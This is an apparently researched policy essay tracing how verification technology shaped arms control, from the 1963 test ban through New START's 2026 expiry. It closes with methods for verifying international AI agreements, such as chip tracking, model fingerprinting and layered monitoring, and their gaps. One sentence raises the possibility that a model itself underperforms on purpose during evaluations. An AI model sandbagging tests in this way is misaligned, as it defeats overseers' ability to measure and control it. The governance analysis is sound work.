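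Soviet leaders said the West would use inspections for spying, an early case of the transparency-security trade-off. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a way around this objection. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and another 10 for the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections a year anywhere in the country, while letting Khrushchev keep his limit of three a year nationwide. But Wiesner also admitted he did not know whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all.

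Richards and Zavales doubt that Kennedy could have won Senate approval for a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on the partial ban within ten days. The treaty contained no verification provisions, because each side assumed that it could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its national technical means. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both governments more willing to compromise.

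The limits of seismology only partly explain why the treaty left out underground tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification on condition that an extensive programme of underground testing continued. Perfect seismology would have removed the argument about inspections, but the military would still have wanted to test. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

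### A treaty that waited sixteen years

After seismic instruments met the standard of 1963, the two governments switched positions on a full ban. By 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a comprehensive treaty while the United States resisted, citing verification and the reliability of its weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. This suggests that verification was not the main obstacle, since better instruments might otherwise have led to progress.

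The treaty that President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed that July merely limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the limit was set. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of these limits.

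The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, although both countries said they were complying with it. The official reason for the delay was that the United States could not measure the size of Soviet tests accurately enough.

American seismologists had difficulty estimating the yield of Soviet tests. Their formula was based largely on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based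 partly on these inflated estimates.

Officials also misstated the remaining uncertainty. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton explosion measuring 150 or less is only about 1 in 40. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such explosions both measuring 150 or less would be about 1 in 1,600.

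Seismologists could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining several types of wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*. A factor of two falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. Combining methods reduces only random errors, so the Americans would still have needed Soviet explosions of known size to correct for the geology.

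The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Inspectors would lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that well-calibrated seismic measurements could be about as accurate. CORRTEX also couldn't detect secret tests, since inspectors had to prepare the site beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete ban.

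In the Joint Verification Experiment that year, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. American officials said the test had complied with the treaty. Two years later, after the governments had agreed on new verification procedures, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

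Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on American administrations that wanted to keep testing. Neither was a neutral observer, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged to put seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986. But the government's behaviour supports their view. In 1987 the White House complained that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a proposal for 12 American stations there, which the Soviets seemed willing to accept.

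Even so, van der Vink and Paine credit the negotiations with changing American attitudes to Soviet compliance and setting a precedent for intrusive monitoring, so the joint work was useful even if some of its supporters wanted it to waste time.

### From joint tests to a comprehensive ban

A slower form of cooperation had begun in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members spent two decades designing and testing a system for countries to share and analyse seismic data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, helped plan the group's third large trial, GSETT-3. Because the group had no treaty to enforce, its members could test the system before their governments had to rely on it.

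There was little political progress during most of this time. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a full ban from 1977 to 1980 and, according to Ringdal (1987), made significant progress on many critical issues before suspending the talks. In 1982, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that the technology to police a ban down to very small explosions already existed and that the remaining issues were political.

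The politics changed around 1990. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, and a public movement in Kazakhstan campaigned to close the test site. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the treaty by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how Russia, France and the United States then suspended testing. Formal negotiations opened in January 1994 and produced a final text in 1996. Seismological research did not create this political opening, but it helped negotiators move quickly, because scientists had already tested much of the monitoring system.

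The treaty provided for 170 seismic stations, the same number as in a network that negotiators had discussed in 1960. By the time of the treaty, such networks could monitor much smaller explosions than they could in 1960.

| Date | Network | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations | Identify 90% of events from 20 kilotons |
| 1958 | Planned Geneva network | Identify 90% from 5 kilotons |
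| 1959 | The same plan, after new tests | Identify 90% from about 20 kilotons |
| Late 1960s | Vela's worldwide network | Identify events from magnitude 4.5: about 1 kiloton at the main Soviet site, or 5 in Nevada |
| 1988 | Stations outside the Soviet Union | Identify about 1 kiloton if nobody hides the test, or 10 despite attempts to hide it |
| 2026 | International Monitoring System | Detect about 0.5 kilotons |

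The estimates are not strictly comparable, because detecting an explosion is easier than identifying it, and most do not allow for deliberate concealment.

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents argued that the United States could not verify it. *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000) disputed much of their argument. But a ban on all tests inevitably covers some explosions too small for seismologists to identify, so a senator who demanded certainty would always have a reason to vote no.

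The network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the head of the organisation that runs it (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

Much smaller explosions are still hard to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that a US official put its magnitude at about 2.75. China denied the accusation. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that its data could not show what had caused them. An outside expert who examined the signal told NPR that it was weak and came from a single station, so nobody could confirm or rule out a test (Connecticut Public, 2026).

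On-site inspections might help settle such disputes, but the treaty allows them only once it enters into force. Nine more countries, including the United States and China, must ratify it before that happens.

### Did science remove the obstacle, or did the standard move?

On one reading of this history, ignorance about earthquakes was a real obstacle, research removed it, and joint testing built enough trust for governments to accept the results. The United States came to demand fewer inspections, and the negotiations in the 1990s moved quickly, both of which support this view.

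The political scientist Nancy Gallagher gives a different account in her history of the test ban negotiations. As Daley summarises her argument, instruments can show how likely a violation is to escape notice, but politicians decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Opponents of a ban can therefore respond to each improvement by asking for more. Decoupling helped them do this because it was possible in principle and nobody could prove that a determined state would fail at it.

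The treatment of the threshold treaty fits Gallagher's account well. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought measurements accurate to a factor of two were good enough, because the Soviet Union could gain little by exploiting the error. The Reagan administration treated the same uncertainty as a fatal flaw. The general definition of effective verification also became stricter. According to the Arms Control Association, Secretary of State James Baker said during the hearings on START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

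Some changes in the standard had technical rather than political reasons, however. The ban on all tests negotiated in the 1990s required more sensitive instruments to verify than the 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974, so it was reasonable to set a higher standard.

Coe and Vaynman object to explanations based on domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the other side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. This argument fits the events of 1963 well, because Khrushchev would not accept seven inspections. It fits the 1980s less well, because the Soviet Union was then willing to admit seismic stations and the American government turned them down.

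The evidence suggests that the obstacles changed over time. Before 1963, poor seismology was a serious constraint on a comprehensive ban, but probably not the decisive one, since the American military wanted to continue testing and the Senate was sceptical. From the late 1960s to about 1990, the main obstacle was political. In the 1990s, governments became willing to stop testing, and existing technology made it easier to reach a treaty.

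Vela was four years old when negotiators gave up on banning underground tests in 1963, and it needed several more years to meet the standard they had argued about. Governments then took almost three decades to agree on a comprehensive treaty.

Starting the seismic research earlier might have helped. If seismologists had known in 1960 what they knew by 1970, the United States would have had much less reason to insist on inspections, at a time when both governments had already accepted a threshold for underground tests. This is the best historical argument for an AI counterpart to Vela. But earlier funding could not have produced all of that knowledge, because seismologists made many of their greatest advances by studying the underground tests that continued after 1963, which a comprehensive ban would have prevented.

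## Was verification technology the binding constraint on other arms agreements?

The test bans show that better instruments can matter a great deal at one time and very little at another. Other agreements help show how often monitoring decides the outcome. For each one, we ask what the parties could already monitor, what changed shortly before they agreed or gave up, and whether a better tool would plausibly have changed the result even if everyone's aims had stayed the same.

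If the answer to the last question is yes, verification technology was the binding constraint. Nobody can rerun history, so the answer rests mostly on timing. If governments reached a deal soon after monitoring improved, while politics stayed much the same, the improvement probably mattered. If they reached it with methods they had used for years, something other than monitoring had changed. A verification tool can also affect what a treaty limits without affecting whether governments agree to one.

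### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and other large warships, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits. Neither treaty provided for inspections. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly over its permitted weight, but the Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered.

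Britain and Germany counted each other's battleships before the First World War, but their talks on limiting them still failed. By the time of the 1922 naval treaty, the war had left governments short of money and voters tired of arms races. The naval treaties ended in the 1930s because of political changes in Japan and Germany, not because battleships had become easier to hide.

Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Inspectors could have dealt with this, since Allied supervisors had checked both aircraft and armies in defeated Germany, and even the French admitted that the system had worked. But Britain refused to let inspectors in because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and if France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The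 United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the transparency-security trade-off prevented a deal. A check that revealed only whether a country was complying would have answered the British objection, but it could not have settled the dispute between France and Germany. France wanted to keep Germany weaker than itself, while Germany demanded equality and walked out of the disarmament conference in 1933.

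### Satellites and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels and allow inspections on their territory. The Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a cap on missile launchers and a treaty limiting missile defences. Both agreements relied on national technical means, such as each side's own satellites, and did not require inspections.

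Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles.

It is less clear whether satellite photography also made the agreement possible. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although their pictures later became much sharper. The military balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missile launchers than the United States.

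American leaders also had their own reasons to negotiate. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes a secret 1967 letter in which President Johnson warned the Soviet premier that building missile defences, and missiles to overcome them, would impose "colossal costs" on both countries. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon pursued several aims at once in the treaty on missile defences.

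Satellites were probably necessary, because the Soviet Union still refused inspectors in 1972 and American officials did not want Soviet inspectors either. But Soviet leaders probably would not have accepted permanent inferiority in 1964, even with sharper satellite images.

### The INF Treaty: a new scanner and a new leader

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify this ban because the launchers could move at night.

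One Soviet factory was difficult to monitor because it had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would keep building the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked alike from outside, but opening every canister would have revealed the SS-25's secrets to inspectors. American experts proposed an X-ray scanner at the factory exit that would measure only the second stage, where the dimensions differed. The Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images showed several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

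Soviet attitudes to inspection changed separately from verification technology. Soviet generals had long argued that inspectors would discover military weaknesses. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had come to think that the generals mainly wanted to hide waste and disorganisation. The Americans had proposed stationing inspectors at factory gates, and Soviet negotiators then offered to let them inside. Some of these offers may have been bluffs, but a government making them was probably not waiting for less intrusive technology.

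Gorbachev also gave way on the terms. President Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up these missiles entirely, so the Soviet Union would scrap weapons already in place while the United States cancelled ones it had yet to deploy. According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle promoted the idea partly because Congress would more readily fund new weapons for an administration that seemed to pursue arms control. Perkovich calls Gorbachev's consent to this proposal surprising.

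The scanner alone would therefore probably not have produced a treaty in 1983, but by 1987 it may have helped to save one, because American officials had realised that they could not accept the inspections anywhere at any time that they had earlier demanded.

Coe and Vaynman count the Soviet change of mind as support for their theory, because Soviet leaders had come to see the trade-off as mild. Egel and Vaynman (2021) likewise argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can shift. If so, new leaders can ease the trade-off without new technology.

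### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States established this only after invading in 2003.

Monitoring from outside was inadequate. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned what it had hidden only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons.

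Inspections threatened Saddam personally. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if openness had not made Iraq less secure, Saddam would have had nothing to lose by admitting inspectors, however intrusive, and there would have been no war. A tool that could detect weapons work while revealing nothing about Saddam's security would have removed a serious objection.

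But this probably would not have been enough. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons, so Iraq could expect little reward for proving that it had met them. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited palaces. By the following March they had found neither weapons stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. It discounted the inspectors' findings, and might have discounted findings from better instruments too.

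### What the 40 per cent figure measures

Coe and Vaynman's three settings are major cases, accounting for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. To estimate how much of that spending resulted from poor verification, one would have to multiply the 40 per cent by the share of the spending that a treaty could have covered, the chance that better monitoring would have produced the treaty, and the share of the savings that governments would not have spent on other weapons. Nobody knows these three values, but if each were one half, the result would be about 5 per cent of the world's military spending.

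Savings from arms agreements often went to other weapons. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, a sceptical history of arms control, Trachtenberg (2021) argues that American agreements did not reduce military spending, and that presidents told the Senate that several of them required full funding for new nuclear weapons. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the administration was using the SALT talks to push Congress into spending more.

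### Why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. Governments signed it anyway, so verification cannot have been the binding constraint on signing. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, believing that such weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly built a huge programme, so the lack of verification did affect what the treaty achieved.

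The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, which visits chemical plants and checks that countries destroy their stockpiles. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site.

Part of the contrast is technical. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, along with particular ingredients and production plants that leave traces. A biological programme can grow its agent from a tiny sample, in the same equipment that makes vaccines. It can then clean the tanks, so an inspector who arrives later learns little about what they held earlier. Vaynman and Volpe also point out that some of the agents are microscopic and have several peaceful uses.

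But technical difficulty does not fully explain why later attempts to add inspections to the biological treaty failed. The United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001 after more than six years of negotiations. American officials said it would not reliably detect cheating, but also that it would expose companies' trade secrets, endanger work on biological defence and weaken export controls.

Each objection calls for a different remedy. Chemical companies had worried about trade secrets too, and negotiators met that concern with "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment and restrict what inspectors see. Biodefence is a purer case of the transparency-security trade-off, because defensive research can reveal a country's vulnerabilities. In their history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States passed up a chance for inspections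 in Russia in the 1990s mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

Better sensors could not have resolved the argument about exports, because several developing countries wanted freer trade in biological equipment in return for accepting inspections, while Western governments wanted to keep their restrictions.

Political change also helped the chemical treaty. The Soviet Union at first insisted that inspections be voluntary and moved towards accepting mandatory ones only from the mid-1980s. American agencies disagreed among themselves. In 1984 the Defense Department favoured unimpeded access to all government facilities, while the State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected to proposing terms that the United States could not itself accept.

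### A warhead test that still has no treaty

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, but never warheads in storage. Under a treaty to dismantle stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning its secret design.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

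1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, for instance from a missile on active duty, where a dummy would be useless to its owner.
2. The host country secretly prepares two sets of detectors. Each set holds the negative of the image that a real warhead should produce when neutrons pass through it.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the object for dismantling.
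4. Neutrons pass through both objects and add a positive image to each negative. If the objects match, both results are blank.

*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes the same idea using photographic film that ends up a flat grey. The host could prepare one negative to suit a dummy, but the inspectors have an even chance of placing it behind the real warhead, which would spoil the image. The dummy passes *n* independent rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. Neutron counts vary at random, so the host has to build matching randomness into the negatives, or the pattern of noise could reveal the warhead's shape.

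Later experiments showed that the physics works. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) used detectors without electronics to compare arrangements of metal cubes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) addressed a different way of cheating, replacing the weapon material with another isotope of the same element. The beam also passes through a foil whose composition the inspectors do not know, which disguises the measurement. Both experiments used stand-ins for warheads.

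The work has continued. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to track warheads using cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that a later disclosure can be checked against the string. The US State Department and five European governments helped fund the research.

Twelve years after the original proposal, no treaty has used any of these methods. They would still need engineering and testing on real warheads, so governments have not had a finished method to refuse. But the prospect of a solution did not lead them to negotiate.

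### New START failed although its inspections had worked

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. The two countries exchanged data and notifications, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. They agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*).

In August 2022 Russia refused to restart New START inspections. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reports that Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, justified the refusal by saying that Western sanctions made it unreasonably hard for Russians to inspect American sites and that an American request to inspect Russian ones looked like a provocation. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and demanded that the United States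 stop supporting Ukraine, according to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists. Russia also stopped sending data, even though this required no travel.

Even then, some monitoring continued. The US State Department found no large-scale breach of the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment came from national technical means. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* warned that the longer inspections were suspended, the less sure each side would become about the other's warheads.

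In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes the American objections that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. China declined to join any talks on disarmament.

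In late September the Kremlin was still saying that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in November that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

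Better verification technology could help with one of these problems. Short-range warheads mostly sit in storage, so a treaty covering them might well need something like the zero-knowledge test. But better technology would not end the war in Ukraine or persuade China to negotiate.

Agreements besides New START have also ended for reasons other than poor verification. Perkovich points out that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and later the nuclear deal with Iran, although Russia and Iran were complying.

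### When do adversaries negotiate at all?

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical problems of verification matter. Weisiger sees little sign of such openness, partly because no recent crisis has frightened leaders as much as the Cuban missile crisis did. Each side also fears that showing interest will encourage the other to demand more concessions.

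*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) offers a theory of when such openings occur. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less certain of its intentions. States that had trusted each other and restrained themselves informally now want a written agreement with some exchange of information, which Vaynman calls hedging. States that had been sure their rival would cheat now see some chance that it won't, and may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

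Suppose, using made-up numbers, that restraint is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring, 4 with light monitoring and 1 with intrusive monitoring. Light monitoring itself lowers the state's payoff by 0.5, and intrusive monitoring lowers it by 1, including the harm from any exposed secrets. No agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
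|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.75 | Informal restraint |
| 15% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.25 | Light monitoring (hedging) |
| 50% | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Intrusive monitoring (risking) |
| 90% | −8.6 | −3.7 | −1.5 | No agreement |

With these numbers, a state will accept an intrusive agreement if it puts the chance that the other side will cheat below 60 per cent. Halving the cost of intrusive monitoring raises that limit to 70 per cent. A better tool can therefore make a deal acceptable to a more suspicious state, but a state that is 90 per cent sure the other side will cheat still refuses.

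Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home, including the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

In this explanation, both technology and politics matter. Upheaval can lead two hostile governments to consider a deal, and they will then need strong monitoring immediately. This explanation fits the interwar naval treaties less well, because those governments could count battleships without intrusive monitoring.

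### Verdicts

The table applies the test to each case. "Contested" means that a reasonable reading of the same evidence supports a different verdict.

| Case | What the parties could monitor | What changed | Would a better tool alone have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Large warships, through spies and the press | Money and public opinion after the war | No |
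| Interwar limits on aircraft and armies | Little without inspectors | No agreement; Germany left the talks in 1933 | Probably not (contested) |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers, by satellite | Sharper satellite pictures and a more equal military balance | Not alone, but satellites were probably necessary (contested) |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Fixed sites, but not mobile missiles | Gorbachev's policy, then narrower inspections | Not in 1983; it may have helped to save the deal in 1987 (contested) |
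| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Too little from outside, and obstructed inspections inside | The United States decided to invade | Possibly, but American aims went beyond disarmament (contested) |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little | The United States had given up its own weapons | No for signing the treaty |
| Biological inspections, rejected in 2001 | Some facilities, with much doubt | The United States rejected the draft | Possibly in part, but not the dispute over exports (contested) |
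| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Stockpiles and plants, with inspectors | Soviet policy and managed access | Not alone (contested) |
| Treaty on stored warheads | Prototype tests on stand-ins | Better methods since 2014, but no negotiations | Not so far |
| New START, suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026 | Deployed forces, with inspections until 2020 | The war in Ukraine and disputes over what to include | No |

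## What would an AI agreement have to check, and what can be checked today?

Governments can count AI chips as they once counted battleships and missile silos, but a count does not show what the chips are doing. Negotiators would therefore have to turn a broad aim, such as slowing AI research, into specific claims that a verifier could test. Proposals for AI agreements rely mainly on five such claims.

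| Claim | What a verifier can use today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no undeclared large data centres | Chip sales records, satellites, power data, spies | A reliable way to find small sites |
| No training run has exceeded a threshold | Inspectors who read the code, or a shutdown | Checks that protect secrets |
| These chips run only approved models | Inspectors on site | Chips that reliably report what they are running |
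| The model in use is the one that evaluators tested | Inspectors who watch the tests or repeat them | Secure hardware and better tests |
| Nobody is doing certain kinds of research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | A way to detect small experiments |

It is especially hard to prove that something does not exist. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it can't easily show that it has no secret team working on one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) recommends that states declare their sites and activities, so that verifiers can check the declarations and look separately for omissions. Chips help because a state has a finite number of them, so the more it can show doing permitted work, the fewer it has left for anything else.

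Matching a deployed model to the one that evaluators tested is easier, in principle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a computer can reduce a model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) to a short fingerprint. The verifier then compares the fingerprints of the tested and deployed models. This works only if both sides trust the chip that computes the fingerprint, and existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. A match also doesn't show that the test was reliable. A developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose, and MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of that work says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

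### The Oxford Martin ratings

Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would survive technical and political change, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same amount of compute produces much more capable AI.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
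- Treaties may have to regulate even those secret uses in detail.

They then rated examples from five families of agreement.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
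| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that the state sending knowledge or chips must be able to tolerate the risk of misuse.

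States can therefore already verify many agreements to share things, but not the limits on data centre activity that pacing would require. The "no" for data centres partly reflects the report's focus on owners with military secrets to protect. The "yes" after five years depends on governments paying for new monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. That answer is also a judgement based on existing research and conversations with specialists, and nobody has tested such a system against a government trying to cheat.

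### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Most methods that work today are in the first two groups.

Satellite images can show data centres and power stations being built. But they may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by its cooling equipment, and they are unlikely to show whether it holds AI chips. Data on electricity use help to estimate a site's size, but neither source shows what the site is computing.

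Chip supply records are more useful because few companies make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print them, and fewer than 20 plants, many of them run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the chips. Verifiers could follow each new chip from the plant to a data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where such chips had gone.

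Inspectors could then visit the declared data centres, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. If 100 of a site's 10,000 declared chips were missing, an inspector who checked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal few secrets, because a visitor sees little besides the layout, the machines and the cables. Visits would reveal more if the site also housed military equipment, so they advise governments to keep that equipment separate.

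Verifiers could estimate how many chips might be hidden by subtracting the chips they have located from the number that manufacturers have sold. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that this subtraction, along with satellite images and electricity data, would make large projects difficult to hide. But if the world had 10 million AI chips and verifiers could account for 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing, and in 2025 developers were training the largest models on tens of thousands. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret sites may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they would not rely on it to find smaller ones.

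People may reveal what satellites and sales records miss. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. A US programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at chemical plants. But a government can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep everyone else away from it. And a state whose spies catch a rival cheating may keep quiet because publishing the evidence would expose its source, a problem political scientists call the disclosure dilemma.

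### Six layers of verification

Every verification method has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six. Each is meant to be enough to verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | Governments may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
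| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with declared uses | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
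| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

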